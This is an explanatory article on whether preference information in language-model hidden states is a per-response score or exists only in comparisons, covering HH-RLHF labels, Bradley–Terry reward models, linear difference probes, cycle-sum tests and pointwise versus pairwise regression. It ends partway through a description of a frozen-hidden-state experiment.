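# Is preference in a language model's hidden states a property of each response or of the comparison between two?

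## Hidden states, probes and preference data

Language models represent text internally as lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers to predict facts about the text, such as which of two responses a person preferred. When a probe predicts this correctly, the hidden states might contain a value for each response on its own, or preference might appear only when the two responses are compared.

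*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a user asks for help understanding how the US presidential election works. One response apologises for not knowing and suggests trying Google. The other confidently explains the Electoral College but gets the number of electors wrong. The honest apology has the label "better". A researcher can run a frozen language model, one whose parameters stay fixed, on the conversation once with each response at the end, without asking it for a verdict. The researcher then records the model's hidden states from both runs and tests whether a classifier can use them to tell which response the person favoured.

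*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) describes two possibilities for what the classifier might find. Each response could have a value of its own, or a response could have value only in comparison with another, as in rock-paper-scissors. Kirin argued for the second possibility in the paper's first version, in April 2026, but withdrew the evidence for it in November. The answer matters for AI training because developers routinely train chatbots using a model that gives each response a single number.

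### From text to one vector per response

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn adds an update to every vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes two parts to the update. Attention brings in information from other tokens, then a small network called an MLP transforms each token's vector separately. A hidden state is a token's vector after a given layer, so a 400-token conversation in a 48-layer model has 19,200 hidden states.

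A classifier needs one vector per response, so researchers choose a layer and then pool the states across tokens. The simplest method keeps only the last token's state. In a typical language model, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can draw on the entire text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats it as a summary for this reason. Mean pooling instead averages the states of all the tokens, which dilutes a signal present in only a few of them. There are many other schemes, and *PoolBench* (2026) compares 19. None is reliably best. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content.

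When two responses to the same conversation differ in length, averaging each one's states together with the conversation's and subtracting the averages leaves some of the shared conversation behind, as Kirin, who uses averaged states, points out. Suppose the conversation has 300 tokens and the responses have 50 and 100. The shared tokens have identical states in both runs, since nothing after them can affect them, but they make up 86% of the first average and 75% of the second. Last-token pooling avoids this problem, but with either method the state of a response also depends on the conversation before it.

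### The HH-RLHF comparisons

Kirin's experiments use HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. The name stands for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". To build it, Bai and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker picked one of two candidate responses, and the conversation continued from that response. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the red-teaming task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the better response there is the one the worker did not pick. Their paper describes about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

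Each record consists of two texts that share the whole conversation except the final response. One text is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the response was preferred to the other one, so a dull response that beat a terrible one gets the same label as an excellent response that beat a good one. The labels also don't record the strength of the preference. Workers could indicate how strongly they felt, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

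The labels are also noisy. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. A classifier can exceed that figure because it can learn the workers' habits. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, a model trained on the workers' labels agreed with the workers more often than the researchers did.

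In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated error-finding tool on several datasets. It flagged 39% of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples as possibly mislabelled, compared with under 4% for HelpSteer, another dataset with human labels. I would not read the 39% as a rate of human error.

It is an automated estimate, and the sample size suggests that the tool evaluated responses one at a time. If "chosen" is read as an absolute grade, such a tool would probably flag many mediocre responses that were chosen only because the alternatives were worse.

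Individual annotators are inconsistent as well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two other collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. The median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated, and the median PluriHarms annotator did so on about a third.

HH-RLHF also uses "preferred" to cover two qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Any single score that fits the whole dataset has to balance the two.

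### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score s, and makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that A wins is about 0.69. B still wins about 31 comparisons in 100, so the model allows for disagreement among annotators. Adding a constant to every score does not change the probabilities, so scores of 101.0 and 100.2 would also give 0.69 (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 1.0 therefore does not mean "good" on any fixed scale. But the model does assume that each item has its own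 underlying strength, and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise.

A reward model puts this assumption into a neural network. In the common design that Lambert describes, developers start with a language model and add a linear head, a set of weights that converts the last token's final hidden state into one number. They run the network on the prompt with the chosen response, then on the prompt with the rejected response, and adjust it to reduce the loss

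−log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected response's score, by more when the prediction was worse. Training usually changes the underlying language model as well as the head.

A reward model trained on pairs of responses scores one response at a time once training is finished. Developers use the score to pick the best of several candidate responses, or as the reward when they train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also describes training on correct-or-incorrect labels and on numerical ratings, which give each response its own target. All these methods produce a per-response score, a number computed from one response in its conversation,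 without its rival. If some preferences exist only in the comparison, such a score cannot capture them fully.

### What a linear probe computes

A probe is a small model that researchers train on hidden states while the language model itself stays frozen. A linear probe has the same form as a reward model's head. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

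score = w·h + b

For a hidden state of three numbers, h = (2.0, 1.0, 0.3), with weights w = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and b = 0, the score is 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.6. The logistic function turns that into a probability of about 0.65. Ordinary logistic regression fits the weights, usually with a penalty on large ones, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit chance patterns in the training data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this method on last-token states, with a label for each sentence.

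Researchers can train two kinds of probe on preference pairs. A difference probe, which Kirin calls the relational probe, trains on the hidden state of one response minus that of the other. A single-response probe trains on one response at a time and labels it chosen or rejected. If the probes are linear, comparing their accuracy cannot determine whether preference is relational.

Success with either probe would show that the hidden states contain information about the person's choice in an easily readable form, but not that the language model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that a state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with its target. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes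 could read the count from the states at the objects' positions, yet swapping those states between images no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping the states changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

Testing whether the model uses the information a probe finds therefore requires an intervention. Amnesic probing removes the hidden state's component along the probe's direction w and measures how the model's behaviour changes. A large change is evidence that the model relied on the information. The absence of a change is harder to interpret, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Another method, steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state and checks whether behaviour shifts as predicted. Human preference labels record people's choices, so even a probe that predicts them very accurately would leave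 open whether the model has any corresponding preference of its own.

Probe accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Guessing gives 50% on a balanced choice between two responses, but beating that is weak evidence. Researchers can also train the same probe on random labels, known as a control task, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A large gap suggests that the probe is doing more than fitting arbitrary patterns. Another baseline is a probe on a network with random weights. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), probes on a randomly re-initialised model still beat chance, though they did far worse than probes on the trained model. Probes on preference data also need to be compared with simple rules, such as always picking the longer response. If people tend to favour long answers, a probe could predict their choices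 from length alone.

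## What "absolute" and "relational" can mean

"Preference is relational" can stand for at least four different claims, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them as evidence for another:

1. People express preferences by comparing things.
2. The probe learned from comparisons.
3. A reader needs both responses' hidden states to predict the choice, because no score computed from each response alone will do.
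4. The language model itself computes preference only when it compares two responses.

People express preferences by comparing, almost by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls preference "a comparative attitude", a relation between options. But comparisons can still reflect a property that each option has on its own. A balance without a set of weights shows only which of two stones is heavier, though each stone has a weight. Comparative data don't require comparative training either, since a probe that takes a single response as input can also learn from them.

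A reader trained on comparisons does not necessarily need both responses once it is trained. Reward models, for example, are trained on pairs of responses but score each response separately.

In Kirin's experiments, the language model is never given the two responses together, so any comparing happens in the probe. If a probe needed both states, that would be a fact about how preference information is arranged in them, and it would not show that the model compares responses.

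Most of the dispute is about whether a reader needs the hidden states of both responses. The claim that it does has to be stated carefully, because every prediction about a pair trivially depends on both responses.

### Scores that subtract and scores that don't

Let g(A, B) be a pair score. The score is positive when a reader predicts that A wins, negative when the reader predicts that B wins, and farther from zero when the prediction is more confident. A convenient choice is the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that people prefer A. A probability of 0.69 gives a score of about 0.8.

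Preference over a set of responses is absolute if some function f, which takes one response at a time, satisfies

g(A, B) = f(A) − f(B)

for every pair in the set. It is relational if no such f exists. Nothing limits how complicated f may be. It could be a linear probe, a deep network or a lookup table, as long as its input is one response in its conversation and never the rival. Kirin compares this case to a price tag. The Bradley–Terry model is the absolute case written as a probability, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out.

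Swapping two responses should flip the sign of any score for which one wins, whether the reader scores each response separately or compares them, so the flip can't distinguish absolute from relational readers. If A beats B with probability 0.69, then B beats A with probability 0.31, and swapping them turns a score of 0.8 into −0.8. A difference between separate scores always flips this way, because f(B) − f(A) is the negative of f(A) − f(B). Relational scores can be made to flip too. Kirin's pair network computes a function of the two responses in both orders and takes half the difference, a method that works for any such function. If the raw outputs are 1.0 for (A, B) and 0.4 for (B, A), the final scores are 0.3 and −0.3.

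### The cycle-sum test

What does separate the two cases is a third response. If g is a subtraction, then going round any three responses gives

g(A, B) + g(B, C) + g(C, A) = f(A) − f(B) + f(B) − f(C) + f(C) − f(A) = 0.

With scores of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, for instance, the differences are 0.8, 0.7 and −1.5, which add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call the left-hand side the cycle sum. If even one triple has a non-zero sum, no such f exists. In their example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Each log-odds score is log 2, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

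Conversely, if every pair has a score and every triple sums to zero, then there is a per-response score f such that g(A, B) = f(A) − f(B) for every pair. We can build f by choosing any one response R as a reference and defining f(X) = g(X, R). Then f(A) − f(B) = g(A, R) − g(B, R), which equals g(A, R) + g(R, B) because g changes sign when its arguments are swapped. Since the scores around A, R and B sum to zero, this equals g(A, B).

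Checking every triangle is not enough when some comparisons are missing, because the scores can still be inconsistent around a longer loop. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) study rankings built from such incomplete data in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. If people compared only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, there would be no triangles to check, but the four scores might still not add up to zero.

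HH-RLHF is an extreme case because it has only two candidate responses per conversation. Scoring every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0 reproduces all the labels, whatever people's actual preferences are, so the labels alone cannot show whether those preferences form a cycle. A researcher can still apply the test to a trained reader by giving it the states of three responses to one prompt and adding up its scores.

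### Rock, paper, scissors with fixed vectors

Suppose a model stores each hand in the game as a vector of length 1 in the plane, with rock at 0°, paper at 120° and scissors at 240°:

- rock = (1, 0)
- paper = (−0.5, 0.866)
- scissors = (−0.5, −0.866)

Score a pair by the sine of A's angle minus B's. In coordinates, if A = (x, y) and B = (x′, y′), that is

g(A, B) = y·x′ − x·y′.

For paper against rock, the score is 0.866 × 1 − (−0.5) × 0 = 0.866, so paper wins. For scissors against paper, it is (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(0.866) = 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866. For rock against scissors, it is 0 × (−0.5) − 1 × (−0.866) = 0.866. Swapping the order within any pair gives −0.866. This pair reader gets all three comparisons right, and the cycle sum is about 2.6.

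Giving each hand a single score cannot capture the rules of rock-paper-scissors. Paper would have to score above rock, scissors above paper and rock above scissors, which would put rock above itself. Scores of 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors get two of the three comparisons right and miss rock against scissors. No assignment does better, and a larger network would not help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the scores are computed. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on four deliberately cyclic datasets. The one-score models reached between 50% and 63% accuracy, under the two-thirds ceiling, while models that combined two vectors reached 100%.

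Each hand's vector is fixed, though. Rock is (1, 0) whether it faces paper or scissors, and a model could compute that vector without any information about paper. The separate vectors contain everything needed to decide the game, even though no hand has a value of its own. Information about each item can therefore be stored separately and yield a preference only when something combines two items. So a reader's need for both states is only weak evidence that the language model compared them.

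The same formula can also produce ordinary rankings. If every vector has 1 as its first coordinate, y·x′ − x·y′ becomes y − y′. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that, leaving borderline cases aside, the game has a cycle through all the players if the origin is inside the shape their points span, and the players fall into a consistent order if it is outside. For example, with the three vectors at 0°, 40° and 80°, the one at 80° beats both others and the one at 40° beats the one at 0°. A probe that multiplies two states together can therefore represent cycles, but whether its scores contain any depends on the states it reads.

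### When only the direction matters

In the 0°, 40° and 80° example, the cycle sum is 0.643 + 0.643 − 0.985, or about 0.30. Because this isn't zero, subtracting per-item scores can't reproduce all three comparison scores. The angle still works as a per-item score for predicting which item wins each comparison, since that requires matching only the direction of each preference, not its strength.

Representing only the direction of preferences requires transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. By a classic result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states for a finite set of options, numbers can represent a preference ordering exactly when it is transitive and complete. An ordering is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.

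In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) consider a finite set of responses in which no pair is tied at exactly 50%. They prove that a reward model can give the majority's choice the higher reward in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

The rock-paper-scissors argument is half of the proof. The other half scores each response by the number of rivals it beats. If A beats B, then by transitivity A beats everything B beats, plus B itself, so A's score is higher.

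Checking triples is enough to detect cycles, because a longer cycle always contains a shorter one. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

The majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. Say a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. A single score per response could represent any one person's ranking, but two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. When Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. So a dataset that pools many annotators, as HH-RLHF does, could be relational even if every annotator's preferences were absolute.

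Even when preferences are transitive, the usual training method can produce the wrong order. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player games in which the first player narrowly beats both others and the second beats the third by a wide margin. For example, if the narrow wins are 55% and the wide one is 95%, the correct order is first, second, third. But a Bradley–Terry fit to all three pairs ranks players by their total winning chances, which are 1.10 for the first player and 1.40 for the second, so it puts the second player on top. Scores that give the correct order exist, but the fit doesn't find them because it is matching the strengths of the preferences.

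A set of preferences can also be relational to a greater or lesser degree. Jiang and colleagues split any set of pair scores into a part that comes from one score per item and a cyclic remainder. When every pair has a score, an item's single score is its average score against the whole set, counting 0 against itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build a reward model with a separate component for each of the two parts.

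In the 55% and 95% game, the averages are 0.13, 0.91 and −1.05. The remainder is 0.98 on each step round the triangle, which is a third of the cycle sum of 2.94. In rock-paper-scissors, all three averages are zero, so only the remainder is left.

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a reader ranks the preferred response first, so it ignores how strong each preference is. A reader of both states could match the strengths of people's preferences much better than any per-response score and still be no more accurate. Equal accuracy for the two kinds of reader is therefore weaker evidence for absolute preference than it looks.

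### Within one prompt and across prompts

Even a preference that passes the cycle-sum test is absolute only in a limited sense. Write the score of response A to prompt x as f(x, A), and add to it any amount b(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The difference between two responses to that prompt is then

[f(x, A) + b(x)] − [f(x, B) + b(x)] = f(x, A) − f(x, B).

The prompt offset b(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so every Bradley–Terry probability and the training loss stay the same. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) explain in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that comparisons within a prompt identify the reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt. Direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on pairs without a separate reward model, relies on this cancellation. Its formula for the reward contains a term that is hard to compute,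 but that term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels too.

Suppose the better answer to a question about elections scores 1.0 and the worse one 0.2, while two answers to a request for a soup recipe score 3.0 and 2.5. The worse recipe scores higher than the better election answer. Subtracting 5 from both recipe scores gives −2.0 and −2.5. The model still favours the better recipe with probability 0.62, but both recipes now rank below both election answers. Both sets of scores fit comparisons within each prompt equally well, so any offset a trained model has between prompts must come from elsewhere, such as its starting weights or the penalty on large weights.

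Offsets matter when a reader labels responses one at a time. With the original four scores, the reader ranks both pairs correctly, for a pair accuracy of 100%. If it instead labels each response as chosen or rejected using one cut-off, it can get at most three of the four right, so its per-response accuracy is at most 75%. A cut-off of 0.6 mislabels the weaker recipe, and a cut-off of 2.7 mislabels the better election answer. Per-response accuracy can therefore be low even when each response has a score that works well within its prompt.

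An absolute preference in this sense also doesn't mean that the winner is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, two people rank three holiday destinations in the same order, Cardiff first, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. One thinks Cardiff would be wonderful, while the other thinks it is only the least bad of three poor options.

### States computed separately and states computed together

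So far, each response's hidden state has come from a run that did not include the other response. Researchers can also put both responses into one input, for example by asking the model which of two summaries is better, and take the hidden states from that run. Zhang and colleagues describe reward models that process the prompt and the two responses in sequence and predict which response is preferred from the last token.

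When a model reads two responses together, its predictions depend on their order. Because the model reads the text in order, only the second response's hidden states can reflect the other response. Shuffling the order during training reduces the problem, but Zhang and colleagues report that the output remains highly asymmetric. Reading pairs also takes more computation. Ten responses need ten runs if the model reads them separately, 45 if it reads every pair together, and 90 if it reads every pair in both orders.

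The definition of "absolute" would also exclude nothing if f could use joint states. Let f(A | B) be a score read from A's state when B is in the context. In rock-paper-scissors, if paper scores 1 next to rock and 0 next to scissors, and the other hands are scored in the same way, then f(A | B) − f(B | A) gives the winner of every pairing. Any pattern of preferences can be written like this, so the definition rules out some patterns only because it requires f to score each response without the rival in context.

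Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but takes it when there is also an orange. Her view of the apple seems to depend on what is next to it. In a reply described in the *Decision Theory* entry, John Broome holds that the desirability of a fully specified option should not depend on what it is compared with. If the setting matters to the chooser, it belongs in the description of the option. Taking the last piece of fruit and taking one of two pieces are then different options, each with its own value. Larry Temkin and others accept instead that different comparisons can make different features salient. A person choosing between cars might weigh speed for one pair, safety for another and beauty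 for a third, so transitivity can fail.

Some researchers go further and hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them. The corresponding claim about a language model is that it computes preference only when it compares responses. Probing states computed separately for each response cannot confirm this, because the model makes no comparison in those runs. A successful probe would not refute it either, because the states might hold features such as politeness and accuracy, which the probe itself learned to add up into a preference. A more direct test is to let the model choose between two responses, alter the hidden state for one of them and see whether the choice changes.

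## Why a linear probe on differences cannot settle the question

A linear probe's score for the difference between two responses' hidden states always equals its score for one response minus its score for the other. So although a difference probe is trained only on comparisons, its success doesn't show that preference lies in the comparison. A gap between difference probes and single-response probes can show how the training method affects a probe, but not whether preference is relational.

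### The same score either way

Take two responses with hidden states hA = (3, 1) and hB = (1, 2), and a probe with weights w = (1, −0.5). The difference between the states is (2, −1), so the difference probe's score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5. If the probe instead scores the responses one at a time, A gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and B gets 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting gives 2.5 again. The two methods agree for any states and any weights, because multiplying each coordinate by its weight and then subtracting gives the same result as subtracting first:

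w·(hA − hB) = w·hA − w·hB

A single-response probe also adds a constant b to every score, but b cancels when the probe ranks a pair. Either kind of probe can therefore both score single responses and rank pairs. Both rank pairs with the same family of functions, as Kirin points out in the corrected paper, so they can represent the same patterns of preference, though training may lead them to different weights.

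A linear probe on differences computes w·(hA − hB) = w·hA − w·hB, so it always gives each response its own score, f(A) = w·hA. In rock-paper-scissors, with the hands stored as vectors 120° apart, a probe with weights (0, 1) gets two of the three games right. No per-response score can get all three right, because the wins form a cycle.

A linear probe on differences can get two of the three comparisons in a preference cycle right. That is 67%, more than the 61.5% that Kirin's difference probe reaches on human preferences, so a linear probe can comfortably beat chance on preferences that are entirely cyclic. It can also fail on preferences that are entirely absolute, if each response's value depends nonlinearly on its hidden state.

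The limit comes from the probe's linearity, not from the subtraction. A nonlinear network that reads only the difference between two states could solve rock-paper-scissors, for instance by computing the sine of three times the difference's angle. The sine is 1 for the winner's vector minus the loser's in all three games, and −1 for the reverse.

The identity also means that a good result for a difference probe is evidence for a per-response score. If the probe ranks 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly, then scoring each response separately by w·h, where h is its hidden state in its conversation, ranks the same pairs correctly. A probe that takes both hidden states as input might still do better, but the difference probe's accuracy can't tell us whether it would.

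Statisticians have used this equivalence for decades. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace it to 1973 work that modeled each competitor's strength as a weighted sum of its features. When strengths take this form, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is the same as running logistic regression on the difference between two competitors' features. A difference probe is therefore a small Bradley–Terry reward model whose features come from a frozen language model.

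The identity also applies to the difference probes that Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) use in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* to find which layers of three language models contain preference information. They train each probe on the chosen state minus the rejected one, labelled 1, and on the negative of that difference, labelled 0, to keep the probe from "relying on absolute activation magnitudes". Subtraction removes whatever the two states have in common, but the trained weights still assign a number to each state. This does not affect their comparison of layers and training methods, since they do not claim that preference is relational.

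Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, take the opposite approach. They train a linear probe to label the last-token states of single responses as chosen or rejected, then pick whichever response in a new pair scores higher. Trained on 500 labelled pairs, the probe ranks 57–62% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly. On Nectar, another preference dataset, their probes exceed 75%, so accuracy here depends far more on the dataset than on whether the probe was trained on differences.

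*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to separate good responses from bad ones, using a language model's hidden state just before it answers a request to rate a response. In one version, the labels depend only on which model wrote the response, not on any judgment of it. Responses from a stronger model are labeled good and those from a weaker model bad. On states from Phi-4, this probe averages 79% pair accuracy across ten benchmarks, while a probe trained on responses that GPT-4's ratings had marked as preferred or rejected averages 80%. But because the model has just been asked to rate the response, these states may contain a judgment that ordinary reading would not produce.

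### Pair accuracy and per-response accuracy

Two probes can also differ in accuracy because researchers give them different tasks. Kirin's first version compared the difference probe's accuracy on pairs with the single-response probe's accuracy on individual responses. These two measures can differ widely even for the same probe.

A prompt offset can push both scores in a pair to the same side of the cut-off, as in the earlier example of election and recipe answers. The probe then labels only one of the two responses correctly, even if it ranks them in the right order.

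A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how large the effect can be. Let each response's score be the sum of three parts:

- a prompt offset, the same for both responses, which varies from prompt to prompt with standard deviation t
- a shift of +m for the chosen response and −m for the rejected one
- independent noise for each response, with standard deviation 1

The offset and the noise follow normal distributions centred on zero, and the cut-off is at zero. The difference between the two scores has mean 2m and standard deviation √2, because it contains two independent noise terms and no offset. Writing Φ(z) for the chance that a standard normal variable is below z,

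pair accuracy = Φ(√2·m)

per-response accuracy = Φ(m / √(1 + t²))

A pair accuracy of 60.8% requires m to be about 0.194. With no prompt offset, the same probe labels only Φ(0.194), or 57.7%, of single responses correctly. Increasing the offset's spread leaves pair accuracy at 60.8% but lowers per-response accuracy, to 54.9% when the spread is 1.2 times the noise and to 51.5% when it is five times the noise.

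Kirin's corrected paper reports accuracies of 60.8% and 54.9% for the single-response probe, so a moderate offset could explain the gap between them. This doesn't show that Kirin's data contain such an offset, because a badly placed cut-off or scores that aren't normally distributed could also lower per-response accuracy.

Even without an offset, choosing between two items is easier than judging one, and researchers who study perception routinely correct for this. *Object-based attention modulates the discrimination of level increments in stop-consonant noise bursts* compares a listening task with one word per trial to a task with two, after multiplying sensitivity in the one-word task by √2, the same factor as in the formula for pair accuracy. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two categories, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015),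 in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, likewise define thresholds for yes–no and forced-choice tasks by a sensitivity of 1 rather than a fixed percentage correct. Under the simple model, a sensitivity of 1 gives 69% correct on single items and 76% on pairs.

A fair comparison requires both probes to rank the same pairs. When they do, the difference probe scores 61.5% and the single-response probe 60.8% in Kirin's corrected results. In the simple model, a prompt offset can lower per-response accuracy towards 50% but never below it, so it could not explain why the single-response probe in Kirin's first version scored far below chance.

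### What each training method rewards

If a gap remains when both probes rank the same pairs, it must come from how researchers trained them. Part of it may come from an incidental difference in the penalty on large weights. Kirin fits the difference probe to 32,000 pairs and the single-response probe to the 64,000 responses in them. The penalty is divided by the number of training examples, so it is twice as strong for the difference probe.

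There is also a systematic difference, which is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose a single-response probe should output +1 for a chosen response and −1 for a rejected one, and it gives a pair scores of 3 and 1. The gap of 2 is exactly right, yet each score is off by 2, so the average squared error is 4. In general, if M is the average of the two scores and D is half the chosen score minus half the rejected score, then

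average squared error = M² + (D − 1)²

In the example, M = 2 and D = 1, so all of the error comes from M. If a difference probe is trained to give the pair a score of 2, its error depends only on D. Training on single responses therefore also penalizes the probe for scoring some prompts higher than others.

The penalty reduces the weight on features that vary a lot between prompts, such as topic, even when those features also help to separate good responses from bad ones. In that case it can lower accuracy, or it can help by making the probe less likely to fit chance patterns. The logistic loss that probes normally use does not divide into two parts as neatly, but it also penalises scores that are too high or too low for both responses in a pair. Epidemiologists face the same choice with matched patients, and often use a logistic regression that depends only on the differences within each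 pair, which cancels whatever the two patients share.

Sun and colleagues trained small networks on frozen language-model representations, either on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss or as ordinary classifiers that treat each response separately. A stronger reward model simulated the annotator, with error rates between 5% and 38%. They used each network to choose the best of 500 responses. Training on pairs worked better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as the labels became noisier.

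Both kinds of network produce one score per response, so the reversal cannot reflect a change in how the language model stores preference. Sun and colleagues also explain why a classifier can work even though "chosen" describes a comparison. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to be chosen across the comparisons it will probably appear in, rather than against one particular alternative, and that estimate is still useful for ranking.

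### When differencing removes a bias

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of training on differences when a labeller gives every response a numerical reward. Value regression fits a score f(x, a) to the reward for response a to prompt x by minimising squared error. Value-difference regression fits f(x, a) − f(x, a′) to the difference between the rewards for responses a and a′ to the same prompt. Both methods produce a score for each response.

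Their main assumption is that the average reward has the form

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

where f belongs to the set of scores that the method can learn, such as weighted sums of the features, and b is a prompt offset of any form. For example, b might be low for difficult questions, if a labeller tends to mark down every answer to them. The offset has no effect on which response is best, but value regression still has to fit it.

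Value regression can rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose a single feature determines quality, and each unit of it adds 1 to the reward. Two responses to one prompt have feature values of 0 and 1, and rewards of 0 and 1. Two responses to another prompt have feature values of 2 and 3, but the labeller subtracts 4 from every reward for that prompt, leaving −2 and −1. The best-fitting straight line through these four points has a slope of −0.6, so value regression would choose the worse response to each prompt. Within each prompt, though, the reward rises by 1 when the feature does, so value-difference regression finds the correct slope of 1.

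More data of the same kind would not help value regression here, because its error comes from bias rather than sampling noise. Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on each method's error when scores are weighted sums of features. The limit for value regression includes a term for the part of the reward that no such score can fit, which remains however many responses the labeller scores, while the limit for value-difference regression lacks this term. They also construct a case in which value regression keeps losing reward while value-difference regression, given enough prompts, almost always chooses perfectly.

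### When differencing loses information

Subtracting rewards also discards their overall level, which is useful information when there is no offset. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a single prompt has two possible responses, a common one with a feature value of 1 and a rare one with a value of 2. The reward is an unknown weight times the feature, plus noise, and the task is to estimate the weight.

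Suppose the rare response appears once among 100 samples. Value regression can use all 100, since the average reward of the common response already estimates the weight. Value-difference regression can learn only from the 99 of 4,950 possible pairs that contain both kinds of response, because in the other pairs the features cancel and leave only noise. Its estimate has about 104 times the variance of the value regression estimate. Value regression loses this advantage if the rewards might contain an unknown offset, because the average reward of the common response would then no longer be enough to estimate the weight.

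Lee and colleagues combined the two effects in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt. The responses were of two types with different values, and for each prompt the less common type appeared only 2% of the time. They measured regret, the average reward lost by choosing the response with the highest score instead of the best one. With no offset, value regression had the lower regret by 0.004. As the offset grew, value-difference regression came to have the lower regret, by 0.019 at an offset size of 0.5 and by 0.25 at a size of 2.

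When the less common type never appeared, value-difference regression could not learn which type was better. Value regression then outperformed it at every offset size tested, by 0.84 with no offset and by 0.57 with the largest. So differencing helps only if the training pairs vary in the respects that matter for the choice.

### An experiment with frozen hidden states

Lee and colleagues also tested both methods on a language model's hidden states. They collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets covering chat, mathematics, programming and summarisation, and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write 1,000 responses to each. They represented each response by the average of its tokens' final-layer states, a vector of 3,072 numbers. They ran the experiment separately with rewards from each of three existing reward models.

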